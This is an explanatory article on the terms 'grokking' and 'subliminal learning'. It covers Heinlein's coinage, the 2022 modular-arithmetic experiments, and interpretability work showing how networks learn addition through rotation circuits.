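# Grokking and subliminal learning: two borrowed names and the mechanisms found behind them

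## Training, overfitting and distillation: the terms needed

Grokking is a pattern in the training of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence. A network first learns to answer its practice examples almost perfectly but still fails on new ones. After further training, often long and with no visible improvement, it answers the new examples correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) observed the pattern in small networks trained on arithmetic and named it in *Grokking*. The word comes from a 1961 novel by the science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein, in which to grok something is to understand it completely.

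Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model (a neural network that produces text) to another through data that has no meaningful relation to the trait. A trait here is a measurable tendency, such as naming owls as a favorite animal. The first model generates the data, and the second shows the trait after training on it. In the best-known case, the data consisted of numbers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarizes that case for a general audience. In psychology, "subliminal" describes a stimulus that affects a person who does not consciously perceive it.

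Someone who reads that a network "grokked" addition will probably assume that the network now understands addition, and perhaps that the understanding came suddenly. "Subliminal learning" suggests a message received below the threshold of awareness, and so a mind that has awareness. Whether these expectations are right depends on what happens inside the networks during training, and readers need a few terms to follow that.

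### Weights, loss and a step of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* explains that a network has roughly as many weights as it has connections between its artificial neurons. The small networks of Power and colleagues had about 400,000, not counting those that encode the input symbols. A network takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its weights in several rounds, and outputs another list of numbers. The intermediate results are called activations. They differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights change only during training.

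Initialization is the choice of a network's weights before training begins. These starting weights are usually random, and they affect the trained network. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained ten speech-recognition networks with the same design and procedure, changing only the random starting weights, and the trained networks differed enough that averaging their predictions helped. A network can also start from the weights of a trained network. In the same paper, a set of "specialist" networks all began as copies of one trained generalist. Two networks have a shared initialization if they start from the same weights, whether random or trained.

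Addition modulo 5 is a task small enough to follow by hand. The answer is the remainder when the sum of two numbers from 0 to 4 is divided by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. The full table has 25 cells, and eight of them are blank here.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | ? |

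Power and colleagues used larger tables of this kind, most of them modulo 97, and compared the task to a Sudoku puzzle. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 3 as larger than 2 or as next to 4. Replacing the digits with five letters would not change the task. The network can learn how the numbers are related only from the filled cells.

For each cell, the network outputs five probabilities, one for each possible answer. The loss measures how bad these probabilities are. Such tasks usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single cell is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. A network that puts a probability of one fifth on each answer has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. With 0.9 on the correct answer the loss is about 0.11, and with 0.99 it is about 0.01. The training loss is the average over the 17 filled cells.

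Training lowers this average a little at a time. For every weight one can calculate how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the researcher picks. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight whose gradient is 2 goes down by 0.002. The computer then recalculates the gradient and takes another step, repeating this thousands or millions of times. With a large dataset, each step uses only a batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Many researchers replace the plain rule with a method called Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's past gradients, so that a few weights with huge gradients don't take far larger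 steps than the rest.

### Memorizing and generalizing

The 17 filled cells are the training set. The eight blanks are the test set (Power and colleagues write "validation set"). They are used only to check what the network does with sums it has not trained on, never in a gradient step.

A network can get the 17 right by memorizing them, so that its weights amount to a lookup table with 17 entries, or by carrying out some calculation equivalent to adding and taking the remainder. Both give a training loss near zero, but they differ on the blanks. A lookup table has no entry for 1 + 1, so there is no reason for its output to beat a guess, which is right one time in five. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) define the two kinds of solution by this difference. Both have a training loss about as low as it can be, and only the loss on the whole task distinguishes them. A network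 can also learn a partly general solution. If it had the 17 entries and also ignored the order of the two numbers, it would get three of the blanks right (0 + 3, 2 + 0 and 2 + 4, because 3 + 0, 0 + 2 and 4 + 2 are filled in) but would still have to guess the other five.

Generalization is good performance on the test set. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warn that the word is also used more loosely, for something closer to carrying a skill over into a new setting, and that confusing the two senses makes systems look more capable than they are. A network that fills in all eight blanks has generalized in the technical sense, but this doesn't show whether it can do sums modulo 7.

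A model overfits when it has high accuracy on the training set but low accuracy on the test set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook explanation that the model has trained for too long or has too many parameters, so it fits the noise in the data as well as the signal. The modulo 5 table has no noise, since every filled cell is correct, so overfitting here can only mean that the model has memorized the cells instead of learning the rule. The standard remedy is to watch the test loss and stop training when it starts to rise.

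That habit is a large part of why grokking surprised people, because grokking appears only when training continues past the usual stopping point. Bertolotti and Cazzola divide a typical run into a memorization phase, in which only the training results improve, a plateau, in which neither training nor test results change much, and a generalization phase, in which test accuracy rises. A plainer name for the whole pattern is delayed generalization, which describes the results and leaves open whether the network understands anything.

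### Weight decay

One addition to the gradient step comes up in nearly every discussion of grokking. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the gradient is:

new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay strength) × old weight − learning rate × gradient

People use weight decay because large weights tend to go with overfitting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that it also keeps the training of today's large language models stable.

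For most of their experiments, Power and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.001 and the decay strength to 1, so each step multiplies the old weight by 0.999. A weight that got no push from the gradient would lose half its size in about 700 steps and be down to 37% after 1,000. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, part of a widely used programming library, has the same default learning rate but a default decay strength of 0.01, so halving takes about 69,000 steps. "With weight decay" can therefore describe very different amounts of shrinkage, which depend as much on the length of the run as on the setting.

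Papers also differ in how they write the rule. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) quotes the original 1988 version, which multiplies each weight by 1 minus the decay strength and leaves out the learning rate. In that version, a decay strength of 1 would erase every weight's current value at every step, so the figure from Power and colleagues only makes sense if the decay strength is multiplied by the learning rate.

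Loshchilov and Hutter mainly distinguish weight decay from the closely related L2 penalty, which adds half the decay strength times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The penalty's gradient is the decay strength times the weight, so adding it to the plain gradient step gives exactly the rule above. Adam gives a different result because it rescales the penalty's gradient together with the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, applies the shrinking separately, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. Papers on grokking use both methods, which are easy to confuse because many programmers also call the L2 penalty "weight decay".

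### Language models and distillation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Van Duijn and colleagues note that one common method splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is the same set-up as in the modulo 5 example, but with many thousands of possible answers instead of five. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. To write text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

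Developers train such a model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, such as one telling the model that it loves owls. It changes no weights and affects the output only while it is present.

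Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton and colleagues introduced the term for a way to make a small network, which needs less computation, perform nearly as well as a large one or a group of them. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible answers, including the wrong ones. For example, a teacher might give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. These probabilities carry information that the label "BMW" leaves out, including something about how the teacher generalizes.

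The student's trainers often have only the text that the teacher wrote. Suppose that, partway through a list of numbers, the teacher gives probability 0.5 to the token "7", 0.3 to "4" and 0.2 to "9". In distillation on full probabilities, the student's target is all three probabilities, whereas in distillation on sampled text it is only the one token sampled from them, say "7". Van Duijn and colleagues note that distillation on sampled text is ordinary fine-tuning on text that a model wrote.

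For a single token, the second method discards nearly all the information that the first one passes on. Over many samples, the student can recover much of it, because half the draws at that point would be "7", three in ten would be "4", and the student's average loss over the draws equals its loss against the full probabilities. In practice, the same run of tokens seldom appears twice, so the student has to learn the teacher's tendencies from thousands of different contexts, each with one noisy draw. Still, a long list of numbers can contain a good deal of statistical information about the model that wrote it, including information that no reader would find by looking at the numbers.

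In Hinton and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment, the student was smaller than the teacher, so the two could not have started from the same weights. In the usual set-up for subliminal learning, teacher and student have a shared initialization, meaning they start from exactly the same weights. For example, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made the teacher by giving a model a system prompt, and the student by fine-tuning the same model without that prompt.

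### How to test a name

A suggestive name is a technical term whose everyday meaning implies claims that nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that once such a term has a technical meaning, later papers confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

A fairly simple way to test a borrowed name is to list what the everyday word implies and check each implication against the mechanism. Take "weight decay" as an example. Radioactive material loses a fixed fraction of what is left in each equal period, and the factor in the update rule shrinks a weight in the same way. But decay also implies ending up at zero, which a weight may not do because the gradient pushes back. Under a steady gradient, the weight settles where the push and the shrinkage cancel, at minus the gradient divided by the decay strength, which can be far from zero. The misleading name does little harm because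 anyone can check the one-line formula. Grokking and subliminal learning have no such formula, so checking what their names imply takes experiments.

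## What "grok" meant in Heinlein's novel and in the 2022 paper

Heinlein coined "grok" in his novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). It is a Martian verb that Valentine Michael Smith, a human raised by Martians, keeps using after an expedition takes him to Earth.

Readers of the novel have to infer what "grok" means until a character called Mahmoud defines it, some 200 pages after Smith first uses it. Rickard (2021) quotes the passage in *Grok*. The word literally means "to drink", but Mahmoud says Smith would accept a hundred other English words as translations, including "fear", "love" and "hate", because to grok something is to understand it so thoroughly that "the observer becomes a part of the process being observed". He compares this to "identically equal" in mathematics. In a cruder example, he says that if he made a stew of his friend Jubal and ate it, he and Jubal would grok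 together and nothing would be lost.

### Is grokking sudden in the novel?

Neither Mahmoud's definition nor the one in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, "to perceive or understand fully", includes speed. World Wide Words' *Grok*, however, defines the verb as gaining an "instant" deep understanding. Its supporting quotation comes from early in the novel, where Smith has "grokked at once" that his doctors mean well. This is weak evidence, since a verb that already meant instant understanding wouldn't need "at once". In the same chapters, Smith groks a nurse's intention only "imperfectly", and he lies still for half an hour considering a visitor's offer to buy his life story without grokking it.

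When new experiences come too fast for Smith to grok, he stores them up to relive later. Larger subjects take far longer. The Martians expect to need about a thousand Earth years to grok another species thoroughly, and they would decide whether to act only after that. Ross's *The Intellectual Martian Society of "Stranger in a Strange Land"* describes grokking as patient contemplation, and Delahoyde's *Robert A. Heinlein* lists "Waiting is, until fullness" among the novel's stock phrases. Delahoyde also suspects that "grok", which comes up constantly, may often mean no more than "understand".

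Two scenes in the novel closely resemble the training curve later called grokking. In one, Smith has been leafing quickly through an encyclopedia and Jubal's law and medical books, and he seems to remember everything in them. When Jubal questions him about one of the books, Smith recites the printed words from memory, although he does not grok them all.

Heinlein sets the other scene at a zoo. Smith, who has never been able to laugh, watches a large monkey steal a peanut from a smaller one and beat it. The victim then beats an even smaller monkey, and Smith starts laughing and can't stop. At home he announces "I grok people!" and explains that people laugh because it hurts so much. By then he has spent more than 300 pages among them. So grokking can happen abruptly in Heinlein too, but here it comes after a very long delay. The different uses share a degree of understanding, but the speed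 varies with the subject.

### From science fiction to programmers' slang

Science-fiction fans and the counterculture writers of the late 1960s quickly adopted the word. It was in the Oxford English Dictionary by 1989, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Grok*. Programmers used it too. A writer in Prospect remembers computer science professors of the 1980s warning that something "might be hard to grok". Not everyone knew it, though. When a user of the early internet forum Usenet asked whether GROK was an acronym, Blumstein (1988), in *GROK THIS!!*, explained that it roughly meant "to understand completely" and was surprised that people had stopped saying it.

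The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives two senses of *grok*, the first of which is intimate and exhaustive knowledge. Someone who groks the programming language LISP can do more than write code in it; they have absorbed its way of thinking and see programming differently as a result. The glossary uses a separate word, "zen", for a similar understanding that comes "in a single brief flash".

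The second sense applies to programs, and can mean "merely sufficient understanding". For example, almost all C compilers now grok the "void" type. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and saying that it groks a type means that it accepts the type and handles it correctly, without implying any insight.

By 2022 the word could therefore mean anything from mystical union to the correct handling of a data type.

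### The experiments of Power and colleagues

Power and colleagues trained networks on about a dozen operations. Most were arithmetic modulo 97, where the full addition table has 9,409 cells, compared with 25 in the modulo 5 example. The others used S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. "Multiplying" two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the result usually depends on the order. The S5 table has 14,400 cells.

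The network received each equation as five symbols: the two elements, the operation sign, the equals sign and the answer. Only the answer counted toward the loss. The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had two layers and more than enough weights to memorize a few thousand answers.

The paper's best-known figure shows a training run on division modulo 97. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 5, for example, 3 divided by 4 is 2, because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Division by zero is impossible, which leaves 9,312 cells. A random half of them formed the training set.

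Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and did not reach the same level until nearly step 1,000,000. In the text, Power and colleagues say the rise began after 1,000 times as many steps as the network needed to fit the training data, which matches the figure only if training accuracy was near perfect by about step 100. If the batches were the paper's usual 512 examples, the network went through its training set about 11,000 times before it did noticeably better than guessing on the other half of the table.

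The validation loss was even more discouraging, because it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Anyone who stopped training when it first rose would have stopped almost at the start.

Power and colleagues chose this extreme case to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They gave the run ten times their usual number of steps and left out weight decay. But they found late generalization on all the operations when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed much closer together.

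They measured how the delay depends on the amount of data using S5, with seven runs for each training set size. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data added 40–50% to the median number of steps before validation accuracy reached 99%. If that 1% means one hundredth of the whole table, or 144 cells, then compounding these increases means that a network trained on 25% of the table needs five to eight times as many steps as one trained on 30%. Fitting the training set itself still took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, took fewer with less data.

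The amount of data needed also depended on the operation. Operations in which the order of the two numbers makes no difference, such as x + y, tended to need less than closely related ones in which it does, such as x − y. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 did not generalize even with 95% of the table for training. Power and colleagues concluded that these networks had just memorized their examples, but they trained them for only 100,000 steps, by which point the network in the division run had barely begun to generalize.

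### The run that somebody forgot to stop

The paper doesn't explain why the network was trained so far past the usual stopping point, but Alethea Power, who led the team, explained it at a conference in San Francisco in September 2022. "One day, we got lucky," Power said. "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." Quanta Magazine, which quotes the talk, reports that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run, and that automatic tests later alerted the others to the network's accuracy on unseen sums.

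MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives a slightly different account. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model must see before it can add any two numbers. They accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to find that the models had learned to add. The article does not mention a vacation or quote Burda or Edwards about the accident.

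The two accounts are compatible if one of the pair was the person on vacation. Power publicly confirmed that somebody let a run go on too long, so that part is fairly well established, but the details are less certain. The famous figure shows a different run from the forgotten one. Both accounts are about addition, while the figure shows division, and Power and colleagues set the length of the figure's run on purpose.

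### How Power and colleagues use the word

Power and colleagues introduce "grokking" in quotation marks and define it by the accuracy curve alone. Long after severe overfitting, they write, validation accuracy "sometimes suddenly begins to increase from chance level toward perfect generalization", and they call this grokking. They also call a learning curve in someone else's paper "grok-like", which makes sense only if the word describes the shape of a curve.

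The abstract is worded less carefully. It describes networks as learning through a process of "grokking" a pattern in the data. The verb now has an object, as it does in Heinlein and in the professors' warnings, and most readers will take the phrase to mean that the network comes to understand the pattern. By the end, the paper uses "grok" without quotation marks for what networks do.

Power and colleagues never mention Heinlein or write that a network understands anything. Journalists brought in the novel's definition. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, for example, explains the term as an understanding so profound that "you essentially merge with it".

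Power and colleagues come closest to such a claim when they remark that the networks that failed had memorized the data "without finding any real patterns". This implies that the successful networks did find some, and their weights offer evidence of it. Power and colleagues took a network trained on modular addition, plotted its output weights for each number as a point in two dimensions, and joined each number to the one 8 higher. The lines formed a circle, which is the right shape for numbers that wrap around after the last one. In a network trained on S5, the rearrangements fell into clusters that match known subdivisions of the group. Only some of the networks had such clear structure. When Power and colleagues write about gaining intuitions, they mean human intuitions, and they speculate that pictures like these could one day help people get a feel for unfamiliar mathematical objects.

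### What the name implies

Someone who takes the name literally will expect a grokking network to come to understand its task suddenly and completely.

Understanding is the hardest of these to test, because the answer depends on which sense of "grok" is meant. In the compiler sense, a network that fills in the whole table correctly has grokked it, and no further test is needed. Heinlein's sense is much more demanding. One part of it, the merging of knower and known, has a counterpart in a neural network, because what the network has learned is stored in its own weights. But this is also true of a network that has only memorized the table, so it doesn't distinguish a network that has grokked from one that hasn't. A more useful test is whether the weights carry out a calculation that works for every pair of numbers, and researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to find out.

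"Grok" has implied complete understanding from the start. The networks in these experiments often reach 100% validation accuracy, which fits that meaning, but Power and colleagues found that a network can generalize while also learning false answers. They gave up to 1,000 training examples wrong answers, taken at random from other examples. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, wrong answers included, and this did little harm to their performance on the rest of the table. A person who grokked division would presumably reject the wrong answers. In a University of Maryland experiment described by Quanta Magazine, however, a network that had grokked could give correct answers even for the examples with errors in them. Whether the learned rule overrides memorized answers seems to depend on the details of training.

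Of the ideas associated with grokking, suddenness has the least basis in Heinlein's novel. It comes mostly from the validation curve and the word "suddenly" in the paper's definition. Only the beginning of the curve's rise is sudden, however. In the division run, the climb to near-perfect validation accuracy took about nine tenths of the steps.

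## Whether a grokking network changes suddenly

A network can change a good deal before its accuracy does. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what calculation a grokking network had learned, then looked for it at earlier points in training.

Their network, a single-layer transformer, learned addition modulo 113 from a random 30% of the table's 12,769 cells. It took in the two numbers and an equals sign, and gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, which a standard formula converts into a probability. The learning rate was 0.001 and the decay strength 1, as in most of Power and colleagues' runs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. The network soon got every training example right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

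### Addition as rotation

The network had learned to add by turning around a circle, as people do with a clock when they work out that five hours after nine is two. Modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 are equally spaced around the circle, so 3 is three sevenths of a turn from 0, and 5 is five sevenths. Adding them gives eight sevenths of a turn, which ends at 1 because a full turn returns to the start. This is the right answer, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, and the method needs no separate step to subtract the 7.

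The network represents a position on the circle by two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the combined turn:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Three sevenths of a turn has coordinates −0.901 and 0.434, and five sevenths has −0.223 and −0.975. The first identity gives 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623, and the second gives −0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782 (with rounding). These are the coordinates of one seventh of a turn.

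The last step compares this position with that of each candidate answer c. The candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is 1 if they coincide and less otherwise. With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors, which score 0.62 modulo 7 and would score 0.998 modulo 113. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency k, each number is k times as far around the circle as at frequency 1. Modulo 7 has only three different frequencies, because 4, 5 and 6 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1. The score of candidate c for 3 + 5 is the sum of cos(2πk(8 − c)/7) over these three frequencies.

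| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

A wrong answer that does well at one frequency does badly at the others, so only the right answer has a high total. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for an odd prime p. When scores are summed over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the right answer gets (p − 1)/2 and every other answer gets −0.5. For p = 113, the totals would be 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for each of the others.

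Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of the 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five waves don't cancel exactly at the wrong answers, but they cancel enough for the right answer to score highest. For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where the right answer scores 1, but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five waves had the same height, this wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

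The network's input weights turn each number into cosines and sines. The attention layer combines information from the different input symbols and, together with the layer of 512 neurons after it, multiplies the cosines and sines. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer and add up the waves.

### Evidence that the network works this way

An algorithm can solve the task without being the one the network uses. Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights using a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies were notably strong in the input weights, and only five of these mattered later in the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. A weighted sum of cosine waves at those five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores, across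 all pairs of inputs and all candidate answers.

Stronger evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. In four more runs with different random starting weights, Nanda and colleagues removed all the key frequencies at once, and the loss rose to between 6.5 and 11. This is worse than guessing at random, since a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7.

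They also did the reverse and removed everything except the key frequencies from the scores. In the main run the loss fell by 70%, which means the rest of the scores had been making the predictions slightly worse. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, since the network already gave nearly all the probability to the correct answers, but it is hard to explain if the waves were a by-product of some other method.

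The algorithm also appears in other runs. The four additional networks each used three or four frequencies, with a different set each time. Nanda and colleagues found variants of the same method in networks with two layers and in networks trained modulo 53 and 109. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats the ablation test on networks trained modulo 31 with different rules for updating the weights. In every run, under both the standard rule and an alternative called DFC, keeping the strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones. The DFC networks relied on more frequencies, needing about nine to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with about seven under the standard rule.

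The description fits some networks less well. Nanda and colleagues trained a few networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With the mildest dropout setting, these networks got about 99.6% of the test answers right, but the cosine formula accounted for only 71–74% of the variation in their output scores.

### Following the circuit through training

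A circuit is a part of a network whose weights together carry out an identifiable computation, such as this addition by rotation. Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could check how much of it was present at any earlier epoch. To do this, they defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly during training and start changing before test accuracy does.

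Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its scores. It is low if the circuit works well, even if other parts of the network still mask its output. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training set when only the key frequencies are removed from its scores. It is low if the network can answer its training examples from memory, and it rises as the answers come to depend on the circuit.

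| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | flat | drops | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle row, the training and test losses hardly moved for 8,000 epochs, while the network went from answering its training examples mostly by memory to answering them mostly by rotation. The circuit was largely in place before test accuracy rose. That rise came only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized solution, which needs larger weights to reach the same training loss.

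Gradient steps keep changing a network after it reaches 100% training accuracy because the loss depends on the probabilities, which can always improve. With the scores in the modulo 7 table, the right answer gets a probability of about 85%. Doubling every score would raise that to over 99% without changing any answer. Weight decay also keeps changing the network.

The five runs had similar phases but different timetables. All of them had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, whereas the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues admit that their measures can't predict when a network will grok. The measures are also retrospective, because one has to train the network to the end to find out which frequencies are the key ones. (They do mention a variant that tests each of the 56 frequencies in turn and needs no such knowledge.)

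### Why the score jumps

Accuracy can change suddenly while the circuit grows gradually, partly because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose the modulo 7 circuit is at half strength, so that the right answer to 3 + 5 scores 1.5 and the wrong ones score −0.25, but leftovers from memorization add 2 to one of the wrong answers. That answer then has the highest score, 1.75, and the network gets the sum wrong. At 60% strength, the right answer scores 1.8 and that wrong answer 1.7, so the network gets the sum right. If the leftovers are about equally strong across the table, many cells will flip from wrong to right at around the same time, although the circuit has grown only slightly.

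*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this kind of analysis to other mathematical groups, gives a similar account of the jump, in which noise from the memorized solution holds back the general algorithm until the algorithm can compete with it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the wave-like features must both exist and connect to the output with a large enough margin. On this view, the mechanism forms slowly, and the score jumps when the mechanism's effect becomes visible.

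This can't be the whole explanation, because the test loss has no such threshold and also dropped steeply during cleanup, as did the sum of the squared weights. Some change inside the network did speed up, though it had begun thousands of epochs earlier.

Nanda and colleagues call the process gradual in their abstract, but in an appendix they still expect circuits to form at an accelerating rate. They speculate that this is because each part of a circuit is useful only if the other parts work. While all the parts are rough, improving one barely lowers the loss, so the gradients are small. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and all the gradients grow together. "Gradual" here therefore means continuous, but not necessarily at a steady pace. Cleanup took 4,600 epochs, about a third of the training up to the end of cleanup, so it was sudden only compared with the long plateau.

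### How early the circuit begins

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first memorizes without using the key frequencies, and the circuit forms afterwards. A study by He and colleagues found more overlap between memorization and circuit formation. They trained a simpler network, with two layers and no attention, on addition modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs and a decay strength of 2. Both groups divide the run into three stages, but they place the boundaries differently.

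By the end of memorization, around step 2,200, single frequencies had already begun to dominate individual neurons, with noise at the other frequencies. He et al. call this a perturbed Fourier solution. If they are right, the network fits the training data partly with a rough version of the circuit it later uses to generalize, so memorizing and generalizing are not separate mechanisms in this network. In the first generalization stage, which lasted until about step 10,000, the dominant frequencies kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and the test loss fell sharply. In the second stage, weight decay drove almost all of the change, and test accuracy rose slowly toward 100%.

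This last stage was very slow, whereas cleanup in the transformer included the sudden drop in test loss. The total size of the transformer's weights fell while the circuit formed, but in the two-layer network it kept growing until the final stage. The two studies differ in architecture, modulus and share of training data, so both could be right about their own networks. In both studies, a circuit takes shape well before the network has finished generalizing.

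The experiment also shows that symmetry alone can produce test accuracy that looks like partial generalization. At the end of memorization, the two-layer network had about 70% of the test pairs right. Its design makes it ignore the order of the two numbers, so, as with the modulo 5 table, it can fill in any test pair whose mirror image is in the training set. It got all the others wrong. Because three quarters of the table was used for training, roughly three quarters of the test pairs would have such a mirror image, which is enough to account for the whole 70%.

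The outcome depends partly on the random starting weights. He et al. show that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner tends to start out stronger and have its input and output waves better aligned. Its growth then accelerates and it outgrows the others. They prove this for a simplified network that starts with very small weights and trains on the complete table. Grokking cannot occur in that setting, because there are no unseen cells.

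Their proof takes the wave description as given. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, ask why training should produce waves, since gradient steps won't necessarily find them just because they can solve the task. Their explanation starts from the data. If one of the two numbers goes up by 1, every answer in its row moves along by 1, and a wave keeps its shape under such a shift. As a result, each frequency develops almost independently of the others early in training, and some grow large enough to survive weight decay while the rest shrink away.

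*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) looks for the circuit in networks that had not generalized at all. Their training data had so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right, but the wave pattern was still present in their weights. When the researchers extracted the positions of the waves and built idealized networks from them, these networks got 95.8% right. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The weights did contain most of the necessary information, but the original networks could not use it, and the researchers knew what to build and supplied the clean wave shapes themselves.

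*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) points out that a circuit's forming before grokking is weak evidence that it causes or predicts grokking, because memorization also comes before grokking in every run. The paper replaces an earlier version that had presented one such early signal as a cause. It also finds that the date at which structure appears depends on the coordinates used to look for it, even with the same network and measure. The evidence of Nanda and colleagues is less open to the objection about timing, because their ablations show that the network's answers depend on the circuit. But their exact date of 1,400 epochs for the start of circuit formation is specific to the measures they used.

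### What still changes after the jump

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested whether a network is more or less finished once its test accuracy is high, as it should be if grokking is a sudden arrival at complete understanding. Truong trained networks far beyond that point and measured the effective rank of their input weights, which is roughly the number of independent directions the weights use. A circle needs only two directions, far fewer than a network needs to memorize.

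In networks without attention that learned addition modulo 59, the effective rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90%, in the runs that grokked fastest. By the end of training it was about 7, which would be enough for three circles. Most of this compression came late, ending a median of 18,000 steps after the rise in accuracy, about as long as the network had taken to grok. At the moment of grokking, the solution would have looked three to five times as complex as it turned out to be.

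The effect was smaller in a transformer, where the effective rank at grokking was about 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Truong traced part of the difference to LayerNorm, a common component that rescales the activations. A transformer without LayerNorm had done 87% of its compression by the time it grokked, but the same transformer with it had done only 25%. These percentages come from a small number of runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

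The internal change therefore begins before the jump in test accuracy and continues after it. A network can get nearly all the answers right while its weights still hold a lot that it will later lose, which matters for whether grokking is complete as well as whether it is sudden.

### Whether the circuit amounts to understanding

The weights of these networks carry out a calculation that works for every pair of numbers. Whether this counts as "understanding" depends on what else understanding requires.

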